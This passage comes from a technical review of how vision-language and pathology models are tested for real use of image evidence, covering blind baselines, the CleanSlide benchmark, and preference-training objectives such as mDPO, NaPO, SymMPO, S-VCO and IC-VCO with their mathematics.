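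On ordinary SNLI examples, a model without the premise scored 70%, and a model trained on the full input scored 91%. On the edited examples, the full-input model averaged about 73%. It scored between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when "neutral" became "entailment". Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the model uses the premise. That seems right, but the drop from 91% could mean that the model also relies partly on shortcuts, or just that the edited examples are harder.

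*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested models on POPE's yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. All of them fell to near chance when the image was missing, and this blind test alone would suggest that they depend on the image. The researchers then used an image generator to replace the object in question with an unrelated one, so the correct answer became "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. They evidently used the image, but much of their confidence came from the surrounding scene.

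A counterfactual swap has its own confound, because a model may react to something irrelevant that changed along with the evidence, such as a trace of the editing. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) therefore pairs each misleading edit with a control. For instance, one edit pastes into the image a sentence denying that the object is there, and the control pastes in a sentence confirming that it is. Reliance on the text is the error rate after the misleading edit minus the error rate after the control. In another check, on two models, placebo edits shifted the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

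The reverse experiment is also useful. *Auditing Failure Attribution* studies AI judges that locate the mistake in a record of another model's work. Its edits move a cue but leave the mistake in place, so any change in the judge's answer comes from the cue. For preference pairs, a researcher could pad the rejected response without changing its claims and check whether the ranking reverses.

### Seventeen pathology models and a blank slide

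Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, combine several of these tests in pathology. The models they test answer questions about whole-slide images, scans of microscope slides of tissue with up to billions of pixels. In a motivating study, they used 129 slides from CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph-node slides for detecting the spread of breast cancer. They asked 17 models the same question about metastasis under three conditions: with a blank image, the whole slide, and only the lesion that experts had marked.

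A model that uses the tissue should do better with the slide than with the blank, and best with the lesion. Most of the models gave identical predictions in all three conditions, including some that read small tiles, some that read whole slides and some that work as agents.

A model might miss a small tumour in a huge image, and the lesion condition rules out that explanation by showing the tumour directly. But the study can't distinguish a model that ignores the tissue from one that processes it and fails to recognise a metastasis. The sample is also small. With 129 slides, a 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 50% extends about 9 points either way, so the identical predictions are stronger evidence than similar accuracies would be.

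### The three layers of CleanSlide

The same researchers then built CleanSlide, a benchmark of 148,654 four-option questions about 9,985 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive. The training and test sets share no patients or source hospitals, since staining can reveal where a slide came from. A language model rewrote questions that gave away their answers. For example, it removed the phrase "showing moderate differentiation" from a question about the grade of a lung tumour, because the phrase practically defines the correct grade, G2.

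The researchers report accuracy on three nested sets of test questions:

- Layer A is the full test set of 28,923 questions.
- Layer B keeps 13,717 of them. Three general-purpose models answered every question without the slide, and the layer contains those on which their most common answer was wrong.
- Layer C keeps the 2,501 questions that all seven models in a larger blind panel got wrong. The panel includes two pathology models, SlideChat and Patho-R1.

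This filtering lowers the scores of the models that took part in it. Random guessing would score 25%, but Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the three models that screened Layer B, has a blind score of 3.06% there because the layer consists largely of questions it had answered wrongly. SlideChat had answered every question in Layer C wrongly without the slide, so its score of 8.76% with the slide mainly measures how often the slide corrected its answers. WSI-LLaVA, which was not on the panel, scores 30.76%, but part of that may come from prior knowledge that the panel lacked. SlideChat's and WSI-LLaVA's scores are therefore not comparable.

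Asadi and colleagues found the same effect with a similar filter. After they removed every question that any of three models could answer blind, GPT-5.1's accuracy on a five-option microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, also below chance. They warn against treating such scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that were not used in the filtering.

### Three measures of evidence use

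*Evidence-weighted accuracy*, or EWA, combines accuracy on Layer B with the slide and with a blank input:

$$\text{EWA} = Acc_{\text{image}} \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{Acc_{\text{image}} - Acc_{\text{blind}}}{1 - Acc_{\text{blind}}}\right)$$

The fraction is the improvement from the slide as a share of the improvement that was possible. For SlideChat, accuracy is 44.72% with the slide and 41.01% without it:

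$$0.4472 \times \frac{0.4472 - 0.4101}{1 - 0.4101} = 0.4472 \times 0.0629 \approx 0.0281$$

That is an EWA of 2.81%. The plain difference of 3.71 points better describes the share of questions that SlideChat answered thanks to the slide. Because EWA multiplies by accuracy, it is higher for models that are already good. For the same gain of 10 points, a model that improves from 20% to 30% has an EWA of 3.75%, while one that improves from 50% to 60% has an EWA of 12%.

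The results for models that read whole slides were as follows (all in %):

| Model | Layer A | Layer B | Blind score on B | EWA | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-LLaVA | 54.00 | 46.62 | 43.44 | 2.62 | 30.76 |
| SlideChat | 62.03 | 44.72 | 41.01 | 2.81 | 8.76 |
| SlideChat, trained on CleanSlide | 75.18 | 62.70 | 56.12 | 9.40 | 42.86 |
| PairSlide | 77.79 | 67.35 | 57.76 | 15.29 | 46.78 |

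PairSlide is the researchers' own model, trained with an objective called Pair-DPO that compares slides with opposite findings. They compare its 15.29% with 2.81% for the best published model. Three general-purpose models have a higher EWA than SlideChat, up to 4.32%, but the researchers used those three to screen Layer B, which lowered their blind scores. Pathology models that read small tiles and were tuned by reinforcement learning reach at most 1.33%.

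In the two SlideChat rows, the version trained on CleanSlide is 18.0 points more accurate than the published one with the slide and 15.1 points more accurate without it. Most of the improvement therefore remains when the model is not shown the slide.

The other two measures use counterfactual pairs. Each pair contains slides $x_A$ and $x_B$ from different patients with the same type of cancer, treated at the same hospital. According to the pathology reports, a finding such as necrosis is present in $x_A$ and absent in $x_B$, so the question $q$ has different correct answers, $y_A$ and $y_B$. *Paired sensitivity* is the average change in the model's probabilities for the answer options:

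$$\text{Sens} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_A, q) - p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_B, q)\rVert_1\big]$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all the options. The sum is 0 if the model gives the options the same probabilities for both slides, and 2 if it moves all its probability from one answer to another.

A model could score well on this measure by reacting to staining or noise, so *directional accuracy* checks whether the answer changes in the right direction. It is the share of pairs in which the model gives $y_A$ to the correct slide, counting only pairs where the two slides get different answers and one of those answers is $y_A$. Changes unrelated to the finding would score 50%. Suppose a model changes its answer in 30 of 100 pairs, $y_A$ is one of the two answers in 24 of those, and the model gives $y_A$ to the correct slide in 16. Its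 directional accuracy is 16/24, or 67%. This measure ignores the 70 pairs in which the answer didn't change, so it should be reported with sensitivity.

PairSlide's directional accuracy is 65.5%, with a confidence interval of 60.8% to 70.2%, so its changes in probability tend to follow the finding. But its sensitivity is only 0.108, meaning that switching to a slide with the opposite finding moves about 5% of its probability on average. The researchers compare this with a sensitivity of 0.084 for a control that trained for the same number of steps without the pair objective. Perfect sensitivity would be an unfair target because a report describes the whole specimen and a slide shows one section of it.

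### Measuring the clinical prior

A text-only language model, Qwen3-32B, answers 41% of CleanSlide's questions correctly. The researchers kept these questions in Layer A and published the blind score because, they argue, diagnosis properly combines what is likely for a given patient with what is visible in the tissue. A pathologist who knows the tumour type has good reason to expect some findings over others, and a model that has learned the same odds has accurate knowledge. Deleting the questions would hide this prior, but the model would still have it.

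The dataset card for *CleanSlide* includes a sample question about which cytoplasmic feature is "typically observed" in a slide of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The answer, a fibrillary background, is medically sound, but a model can answer correctly without seeing any slide. Pathologists who reviewed questions imported from older benchmarks estimated that 82% of them need the slide (confidence interval 63% to 96%) and judged the marked answer medically correct for about 86%.

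Memorized cases can also raise a model's blind score. Several published models were trained on datasets that draw on the same archive as CleanSlide, so they may recall some of its cases. The researchers therefore treat these models' blind scores and accuracies on CleanSlide as upper bounds, and they also tested the models on two outside collections. On the larger one, BCNB, SlideChat scored 50.91% with the slide and 44.76% without it, compared with 58.98% and 49.41% for PairSlide. Four of the eight tile-reading models did worse with the slide than without it.

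### A short test protocol

1. Run the model on the same items with and without the context, and report accuracy beside the blind score. Include the score for random guessing and for always giving the most common answer.
2. Repeat the blind run with different blanks and prompts. Some models cannot run without an image, and *HumanVQA* (2026) gave those a plain grey one.
3. Remove other parts of the input separately. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, removes the image in one run and the question in another. To isolate response-only shortcuts in a preference test, remove both at once.
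4. Build paired items in which one question has different correct answers for two similar contexts, and give credit only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the context can get half of the individual answers right, but it gets no pair right.
5. Add a control edit that alters the context about as much without changing the correct answer, and subtract its effect.
6. Choose the models that filter the questions before testing begins, and do not rank them against models that took no part.
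7. Give a confidence interval for the difference between the two runs, and resample whole patients, photographs or documents, because questions about the same one are not independent. On CPTAC, the smaller outside collection in the pathology study, SlideChat scored 42.50% with the slide and 37.08% without it. With only 240 questions, the interval around the first figure runs from 36.25% to 48.76% and includes the second.

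## Training on images with the images removed, and the mDPO objective

In *mDPO* (2024), Wang and colleagues found that removing the images from a vision-language model's preference training data barely changed its score on MMHalBench, a hallucination benchmark. If the training had taught the model to use images, removing them should have made the score worse. They tuned Bunny-v1.0-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a project in which GPT-4V had rated responses about images. Then they repeated the training with every image removed. If anything, the model trained without images did slightly better.

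Wang and colleagues named the problem *unconditional preference*, meaning that the model learns to prefer a kind of response whatever the image shows. On their project page, they attribute it to DPO training, which in practice may favour preferences that depend on language alone, even though DPO's implicit reward in theory depends on everything in the context.

### What the no-image result supports

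For this model and dataset, including the images in training added no measurable benefit, but the benchmark could hardly have detected one. MMHalBench has 96 questions, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6. Bunny averaged 2.11 before tuning and 2.28 after DPO with images, a total gain of about 16 points out of a possible 576. If the standard deviation across questions is 2, which is plausible on this scale, the 95% confidence interval around an average extends 0.4 either way. The result would be much stronger if DPO had helped a lot with images and just as much without them.

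The GPT-4 judge adds more uncertainty. It relies on text annotations of the images, and *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as unreliable on this benchmark because the annotations are incomplete.

We also can't tell from similar scores what the two models learned. In a control experiment in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), DPO on random pairs reduced hallucination in image captions about as much as DPO on labelled pairs. A benchmark gain after DPO may therefore have little to do with the preference labels, whether or not training includes the images.

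The dataset could also explain the result. In some image datasets, text-only reward models can pick the chosen response in about 85% of the pairs, which leaves little to learn from the images. If so, the same model might use images well after training on pairs that require them.

Both versions of Bunny received the images during the test, and both had learned to process images before preference training began, so the experiment does not show that the tuned model never uses images. DPO can fail to improve that ability without destroying it. Testing whether DPO weakens it would require comparing blind scores before and after tuning, as in the Patho-R1 comparison in pathology.

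### The three losses of mDPO

Wang and colleagues' remedy keeps the DPO loss and adds two more. With the context split into an image $m$ and a question $q$, and $\hat r$ again standing for the implicit reward, mDPO minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y_w) - \hat r(m,q,y_l)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{cond}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y_w) - \hat r(m',q,y_w)\big)$$

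$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y_w) - \delta\big)$$

The first is ordinary DPO. The second is the conditional preference objective. It holds the chosen response fixed and compares two images, the original $m$ and a rejected image $m'$, which mDPO makes by cropping the original. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more probability with the original image than with the crop. The response-only part of the reward cancels here, so making cautious or detailed answers more likely in general does not reduce this loss. (Deng and colleagues object that the partition functions of the two images differ and therefore do not cancel.)

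DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's reward falls further. The third loss, the anchor, counters this by penalizing the model when the chosen response's reward drops below a fixed value $\delta$, normally zero. With $\delta = 0$, the anchor pushes the model to make the chosen response more likely than the reference model does.

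In the earlier bench example, the honest answer had an implicit reward of +0.4 and the invented name had −0.6, which gave a DPO loss of 0.313. Suppose the honest answer has a reward of +0.1 with the cropped photograph. The conditional loss is then $-\ln \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.554$ and the anchor loss is $-\ln \sigma(0.4) \approx 0.513$. All three losses started at 0.693.

Suppose instead that training had lowered the reward of the honest answer to −0.2 and that of the invented name to −0.8. The DPO loss would still have fallen to 0.437, even though the honest answer had become less likely. The anchor loss would have risen to 0.798, which counteracts the change.

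The conditional loss also fits this example poorly. "The photograph does not show the name" is true of both the original photograph and the crop, yet the loss rewards the model for scoring this answer lower with the crop than with the original. The loss makes more sense for responses that describe something visible, because the crop may remove what they describe.

### What mDPO improved

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny with mDPO on the same 10,000 pairs. They also tested versions without one of the added losses. On MMHalBench, the scores out of 6 were as follows:

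| Training | All questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 2.11 | 0.83 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 1.50 |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 4.17 |
| mDPO without the conditional loss | 2.36 | |
| mDPO without the anchor | 2.50 | |

The adversarial questions contain a false premise about the image. The DPO-tuned model often answered as if the premise were true, while the mDPO-tuned model was more likely to detect that the image contradicted it. A model has to use the image to answer these questions correctly, so the improvement from 1.50 to 4.17 is good evidence for mDPO.

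But the adversarial gain comes from only 12 questions, since the benchmark has eight types of question with 12 each. The total score on those 12 was 18 out of 72 with DPO and 50 with mDPO, and this difference accounts for about half of mDPO's total lead. On the other seven types together, the average score per question rises from about 2.4 to 2.8.

The two added losses seem to help more together than the sum of their separate effects. Adding only the anchor to DPO raises the score by 0.08, adding only the conditional loss raises it by 0.22, and adding both raises it by 0.68. This may be because the conditional loss, like DPO, depends only on a difference, so the model can reduce it by making the chosen response less likely with both images, as long as the drop is larger for the crop. The anchor discourages this. With only 96 questions, though, the smaller differences could be noise.

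The gain was smaller for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older model, which scored 2.14 on MMHalBench with DPO and 2.39 with mDPO. The difference was clearer on Object HalBench, which measures how often a description mentions an object that is not in the image. That happened in 49.0% of responses with DPO and 35.7% with mDPO.

In Wang and colleagues' human evaluation on MMHalBench, annotators judged mDPO's answer to be at least as good as DPO's on 89% of the questions. This figure includes ties, so it is not a win rate, but it shows that mDPO's advantage was not just a result of how GPT-4 scored the answers. mDPO also remained effective with different amounts of training data, whereas more data did not reliably help DPO. That fits unconditional preference, since more pairs with the same wording cues would teach a model little new.

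Some of the reduction in hallucinations may come from descriptions that mention fewer objects. On AMBER, another benchmark of image descriptions, Bunny's descriptions covered 74.1% of the annotated objects after DPO and 67.4% after mDPO. Leaving out uncertain objects will reduce hallucinations even if the model is no better at recognizing what is in the image.

Other methods with an image comparison show the same pattern. Coverage fell from 61.0% with DPO to 57.8% with CHiP, Fu and colleagues' method. In *PEA-DPO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a drop from 51.0% to 46.7% when they applied their method to LLaVA-v1.5-7B, and they describe the resulting model as slightly conservative. They point out that the standard hallucination measure doesn't penalize short responses, so they also checked how many real objects the descriptions mentioned. On Object HalBench, their model hallucinated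 in 4.3% of responses, against 10.3% for the strongest competing method, and mentioned nearly as many real objects (52.3% against 54.5%). Shorter answers therefore cannot explain all of their improvement.

### Did the tuned model neglect images before tuning?

Preference training may cause a model to neglect images, as the term "unconditional preference" suggests, or the model may have neglected them from the start and failed to learn better. Distinguishing the two requires running the same test before and after preference training, which only some of the follow-up studies did.

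Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, asked whether a model tuned on text preferences learns to connect images with text or just memorises the preferred text. They tested a tuned model on 100 images with and without heavy noise, and its performance differed by only 9%. The model's attention also fell mainly on the surroundings rather than the object in the question.

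This test covers the model only after tuning, so it can't show where the neglect came from. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret, because a noisy image may still reveal the object and some questions have an obvious answer whatever the image shows.

Their method, MFPO, resembles mDPO. It adds a comparison between the original image and a version with noise in the important regions, plus a margin loss that works much like the anchor. Without the margin loss, the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during training, which is the weakness that the anchor is meant to correct. They trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the RLHF-V pairs and measured hallucinations on Object HalBench:

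| Training | Responses with an invented object |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 53.6% |
| MFPO without the image comparison | 21.9% |
| MFPO without the response comparison | 24.4% |
| MFPO | 13.4% |
| mDPO on the same pairs | 29.3% |

The model trained without the ordinary DPO loss did almost as well as the one trained without the image comparison. This shows that a model can learn much from comparing images for one fixed response. However, every version also makes the human-corrected responses more likely, so some of the gain could come from imitating careful writing. On MMHalBench, MFPO raised the base model's score on adversarial questions from 1.08 to 3.67. As with mDPO, the gain on these questions accounts for about half of the overall improvement.

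MFPO trains on easy examples before hard ones, which mDPO doesn't do. This explains only a little of MFPO's lead over mDPO, because MFPO still reached 16.0% when it trained on all the examples at once.

Fu and colleagues did compare a model before and after DPO, but they compared its internal representations rather than its answers. They used 150 images, each with an accurate description and one containing hallucinations. They fed each image and description separately to LLaVA-1.6 and recorded the hidden representation of the last token. They argue that in a well-aligned model, an image's representation should be close to that of its accurate description and far from that of the false one.

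In a three-dimensional projection, the images and their descriptions were far apart in the original model, and DPO did not bring them together. Adding an image comparison did. This points to a weakness that was already present and that DPO failed to repair. (The paper is inconsistent about hallucinated text. The introduction states that DPO struggles to separate it from accurate text, while the later analysis finds that it can.)

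This measurement does not directly show that the model neglects images, though. The model received each image without a description and each description without an image, so the experiment did not test whether an image changes the model's response. Two representations can also be far apart and still carry the same information.

CHiP combines an image comparison with finer-grained text comparisons, which give extra weight to the segments that differ between the two responses. On Object HalBench, 14.1% of LLaVA-1.6's responses contained hallucinations, compared with 11.0% after DPO and 4.9% after CHiP. Adding just the image comparison to DPO lowered the rate to 9.8%, while removing it from the full method raised the rate to 9.2%. As with mDPO, the image comparison was much more useful in combination with other losses. When people compared CHiP's and DPO's answers on MMHalBench, they preferred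 CHiP's on 24% of the questions and saw no difference on 63.5%.

Feng and colleagues used a similar before-and-after design with images alone. They compared representations of 200 original images with representations of the same images after removing the most important content. The two groups largely overlapped, both in the original LLaVA model and after DPO. If this overlap reflects neglect of the images, the neglect was there before preference training. But the overlap is weak evidence of neglect because photographs of 200 different scenes vary a lot. Removing an object from each might shift every representation in a consistent way and still leave the two groups largely overlapping. Measuring how much each image's representation changes when its content is removed would be more informative.

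### Where DPO helped and mDPO did not

The clearest behavioural evidence comes from Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*. They used VLind-Bench, which tests whether a model falls back on common sense or on language priors when it should use the image. A typical error of this kind is to call a polar bear brown because most bears are brown. They tested LLaVA-v1.5 before preference training, after DPO, after mDPO on the same data, and after their own method, NaPO. Higher is better in every column:

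| Model | Training | VLind-Bench, commonsense bias | VLind-Bench, language prior | MMHalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None beyond the base model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.11 |
| 7B | DPO | 39.4 | 25.4 | 3.23 |
| 7B | mDPO | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.28 |
| 7B | NaPO | 58.9 | 44.0 | 3.31 |
| 13B | None beyond the base model | 31.5 | 20.9 | 3.03 |
| 13B | DPO | 37.1 | 21.2 | 3.39 |
| 13B | mDPO | 32.8 | 16.9 | 3.72 |
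| 13B | NaPO | 42.1 | 25.1 | 3.55 |

The smaller model did badly before any preference training. Ordinary DPO improved it a great deal, and mDPO left it almost unchanged. The only score that preference training made worse was the larger model's language-prior score after mDPO. These results contradict the simple account that DPO causes models to neglect the image and mDPO fixes the problem.

A score of exactly 0.0 looks more like the result of a fixed response pattern, such as giving the same answer to every question, than an inability to use images, especially since the 13B model scored 31.5 and 20.9 without preference training. DPO may have broken this pattern without teaching the model much about images. It had little effect on the 13B model, which didn't have this problem.

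On MMHalBench, mDPO beat DPO by only 0.05 on the smaller model, compared with 0.25 in Wang and colleagues' experiment on the same model. Some comparisons from 2026 also found smaller gains. One likely reason is the training data. Here both methods trained on RLAIF-V, whose labels come from open-source models, and DPO alone raised the score from 2.11 to 3.23, leaving less for mDPO's additional loss to correct. On the larger model, mDPO still had the best MMHalBench score of all.

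Zhang and colleagues suggest that mDPO reduces hallucinations but not reliance on language priors because of what its loss discourages. mDPO makes a good response less likely when the image is missing or damaged, but it does not directly make a bad guess less likely when the image is present. NaPO does this by having the model answer with the image masked and using that answer as a rejected response. In the polar bear example, the rejected response is the model's guess of "brown" without the image. NaPO also masks the question to produce a second set of rejected responses, which tend to be irrelevant descriptions of the image.

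Like the pairs in P²-DPO, these pairs allow response-only shortcuts, because a response written without the image may differ from the chosen one in length or style. The model can also guess correctly, such as when the bear in the image is brown, and then the "rejected" answer is correct and the label is wrong.

NaPO reduces the influence of such labels by changing the loss. If $s$ is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference, the DPO loss is $-\log s$, and NaPO uses

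$$L_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1 - s^{\,k}}{k}, \qquad 0 < k \le 1$$

The NaPO loss becomes the DPO loss as $k$ approaches zero. Larger values of $k$ give less weight to pairs where the model gives the label a low probability. DPO weights a pair by $1 - s$, while NaPO weights it by $s^k(1-s)$. For a pair with $s = 0.1$, the weight is 0.9 in DPO and about 0.28 in NaPO with $k = 0.5$. The lower weight reduces the influence of wrong labels, but also that of correctly labelled pairs on which a shortcut fails.

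Most of NaPO's improvement over DPO on VLind-Bench came from its noise-aware loss. With the new rejected responses but ordinary DPO losses, the smaller model scored 43.4 on commonsense bias and 32.2 on language priors, 4.0 and 6.8 points more than with DPO on the original data. The noise-aware loss added another 15.5 and 11.8 points. NaPO also beat DPO when Zhang and colleagues kept the amount of training data the same as in the original dataset, scoring 51.3 and 40.9.

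Preference training can also create a bias against images if the pairs reward it. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) applied DPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 1,834 pairs that preferred a factually correct answer to one that followed misleading evidence in an image. The tuned model followed misleading images less often overall. With the image and text in one order, its excessive reliance on the image decreased, but in the other order, its excessive reliance on the text increased. Preference training did cause the change here, but these pairs explicitly taught the model to distrust images, which ordinary preference data do not.

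## The mathematics of comparing two contexts for one response

mDPO's conditional loss keeps the response fixed and compares two images. This cancels the response-only part of the reward but brings back the partition function, which drops out of DPO only because DPO compares two responses in the same context. Deng and colleagues, and Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, argue that losses like mDPO's are therefore inconsistent with the theory behind DPO. Their algebra is correct, but it is less clear that the inconsistency harms training.

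### The leftover term

The derivation starts from the same equation as DPO. For an image $m$, a question $q$ and a response $y$, the reward is

$$r(m,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)} + \beta \log Z(m,q)$$

Writing the same equation for a second image $m'$ and subtracting it gives

$$r(m,q,y) - r(m',q,y) = \left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid m',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m',q)}\right] + \beta \log \frac{Z(m,q)}{Z(m',q)}$$

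mDPO's conditional loss uses the bracket and omits the last term. The reference model's probabilities and the rewards, which together determine $Z$, can both change with the image, so the last term is usually not zero.

The bench example shows the effect. Answer $a$ gives no name and answer $b$ names the park, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. For photograph $A$, which has no inscription, the rewards are 2 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so $\log Z \approx 0.82$ as before. In photograph $B$ the name is legible, so the rewards are reversed. Suppose the reference model ignores the photograph and keeps the same probabilities. Then $Z = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times e^2 \approx 6.11$, and $\log Z \approx 1.81$. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal model's implicit rewards are the true rewards minus $\log Z$:

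| | Answer a: gives no name | Answer b: names the park |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A: no inscription | 2 − 0.82 = 1.18 | 0 − 0.82 = −0.82 |
| Photograph B: legible name | 0 − 1.81 = −1.81 | 2 − 1.81 = 0.19 |

DPO compares the answers within a row, and in both rows the implicit rewards differ by the true amount, 2. The conditional loss compares the photographs within a column, where the true difference is also 2, but the implicit rewards differ by 2.99 for $a$ and 1.01 for $b$. The same ratio of partition functions causes both errors, so they are equal and opposite.

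### A contrast that cancels both

Combining all four cells removes the errors:

$$r(A,a) + r(B,b) - r(A,b) - r(B,a)$$

Each photograph and each answer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so terms that depend only on the photograph, including $\log Z$, cancel, and so do terms that depend only on the answer. The remainder, which statisticians call a difference in differences, measures how much better the two answers fit their own photographs than each other's. The implicit rewards in the table give 1.18 + 0.19 + 0.82 + 1.81 = 4, which matches the true rewards.

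A loss could put this whole contrast inside one sigmoid, but it could then be low even when a ranking is wrong. In an earlier example, a reward model scored the answer without a name 3 points higher for the original photograph and 1 point higher for the legible one, where that answer is wrong. The four-way contrast is 3 − 1 = 2, so the loss is only 0.127. The loss cancels the response-only part of the scores, so it cannot correct that part, which still influences the model's choice when it answers a question about one photograph.

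### Why separate sigmoids cancel only in part

SymMPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, compares the answers within each row and gives each row its own sigmoid. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the leads that the two photographs give to their correct answers, and let $h$ be the response-only lead of $a$ over $b$. The loss for the two rows is

$$L = -\log \sigma(s_A + h) - \log \sigma(s_B - h)$$

The $h$ terms would cancel in the sum of the two margins, but they remain in the loss, which adds the logarithms of the margins' sigmoids. If a model ignores the photographs, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are zero, and the loss reaches its minimum of $2 \times 0.693$ at $h = 0$. A response-only shortcut therefore cannot lower the loss by itself, as it can in ordinary DPO.

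The shortcut can still lower the loss when a model handles one photograph better than the other. With $s_A = 3$ and $s_B = 1$, the loss falls from 0.362 at $h = 0$ to 0.254 at $h = -1$, because a general preference for naming the park moves some of the margin from the easy photograph to the hard one. This is why Zhang and colleagues, in their work on pathology slides, object that SymMPO cancels the response-only part only in aggregate.

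Comparing within columns cancels the response-only part, but anything that depends only on the photograph enters one column with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. This includes the leftover partition functions and shortcuts in the image. If photograph $B$ is an edited copy with visible traces of editing, a model could make both answers less likely whenever it detects those traces. This would lower the loss in the column for $a$ and raise it in the column for $b$. mDPO uses only the column for the chosen response, so it has no second column to offset the shortcut.

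| Comparison | Response-only part | Part that depends only on the context |
|---|---|---|
| One row (DPO) | Stays | Cancels |
| One column (mDPO's conditional loss) | Cancels | Stays |
| Two rows, separate sigmoids | Cancels only in the sum | Cancels |
| Two columns, separate sigmoids | Cancels | Cancels only in the sum |
| All four cells in one sigmoid | Cancels | Cancels |

### S-VCO: two columns and a missing image

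Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, use the columns and add a third context, the question without any image. Their method, S-VCO, has two losses for answer $a$:

$$L_{\text{attend}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(A,a) - \hat r(\varnothing,a)\big), \qquad L_{\text{reject}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(\varnothing,a) - \hat r(B,a)\big)$$

The first loss rewards the model for giving the answer more probability with the matching photograph than with none, and the second for giving it less probability with the contradicting photograph than with none. Two more losses do the same for answer $b$ with the photographs swapped. *OViP* (2025) describes a similar symmetrical image loss.

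S-VCO was motivated by a test of perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text lower probability. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of captions with a matching image, a contradicting image and no image. A model that uses images well should have the lowest perplexity with the matching image. Over 1,000 examples, perplexity was lowest without an image and highest with the matching one. An image can make a model expect a longer description instead of a short caption, which may help explain why perplexity was lowest without one. But that does not explain why perplexity was higher with the matching image than with the contradicting one.

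They then trained two models on the same set of paired images with different objectives and averaged the relative improvement over nine measures:

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +7.5% | +4.7% |
| mDPO | +1.4% | +4.7% |
| S-VCO, answer a only | | +6.0% |
| S-VCO | +12.2% | +8.6% |

Every comparison in S-VCO has a partition term that doesn't cancel, yet S-VCO did better than DPO, which has no such term left over. Adding the second answer also helped, as expected if symmetry discourages image shortcuts. However, more than half of S-VCO's average gain on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave comes from two measures on MMHalBench, a small benchmark.

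### SymMPO: two rows and a margin penalty

SymMPO needs a correct answer for each image. To get these answers, Liu and colleagues had one model caption the images and another rewrite sampled responses to agree with the captions. In their tests, SymMPO beat mDPO with every kind of second image except a black one, for which there is no meaningful correct answer.

The full loss contains ordinary DPO, the two rows, an anchor for each correct answer, and a penalty on the squared difference between the two row margins. The stated reason for the penalty is that two similar images should produce similar margins. In the notation above, the penalty is proportional to $(s_A - s_B + 2h)^2$, so it directly penalizes the response-only lead $h$ when the model handles both photographs equally well. But its weight is only 0.0001, so a difference of 20 in log probability between the margins adds 0.04 to the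 loss.

They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each method on the same 21,400 examples:

| Training | AMBER, accuracy | MMHalBench | Object HalBench, responses with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.3% | 2.44 | 12.9% |
| mDPO | 80.6% | 2.71 | 19.9% |
| SymMPO | 82.6% | 2.89 | 19.5% |
| SymMPO without the two rows | 81.7% | 2.53 | 18.1% |

SymMPO did slightly better than mDPO on all three benchmarks. But most of its lead over DPO on AMBER remained when Liu and colleagues removed the two rows, so that lead came mainly from the anchors and the margin penalty. DPO hallucinated least on Object HalBench. They suggest this is because their automatic captions missed the fine details that benchmark tests.

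### IC-VCO: both images in one prompt

Deng and colleagues put both images in the same prompt and add an instruction to respond based on the first or the second one. Their method is called IC-VCO, for in-context visual contrastive optimization. Let $M$ be the two images in random order, and let $q_A$ be the question with an instruction to use photograph $A$. The loss for $A$ is

$$L_{\text{multi}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(M,q_A,a) - \hat r(M,q_A,b)\big)$$

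In a second loss, the instruction names photograph $B$ and the preferred answer is $b$. The two answers in each loss have the same prompt, so the partition function cancels. The response-only part remains in each loss and changes sign between them, as in SymMPO. Unlike in SymMPO, the model is given both images and must use the one the instruction names.

In normal use, a model usually gets one image, so IC-VCO also trains with ordinary DPO on each image separately. A distillation loss links the two kinds of training. Let $p_{\text{multi}}$ be the probability that the model assigns to the correct preference with both images in the prompt, and $p_{\text{single}}$ the same probability with one image. The distillation loss is

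$$L_{\text{dist}} = -\big[p_{\text{multi}} \log p_{\text{single}} + (1 - p_{\text{multi}}) \log (1 - p_{\text{single}})\big]$$

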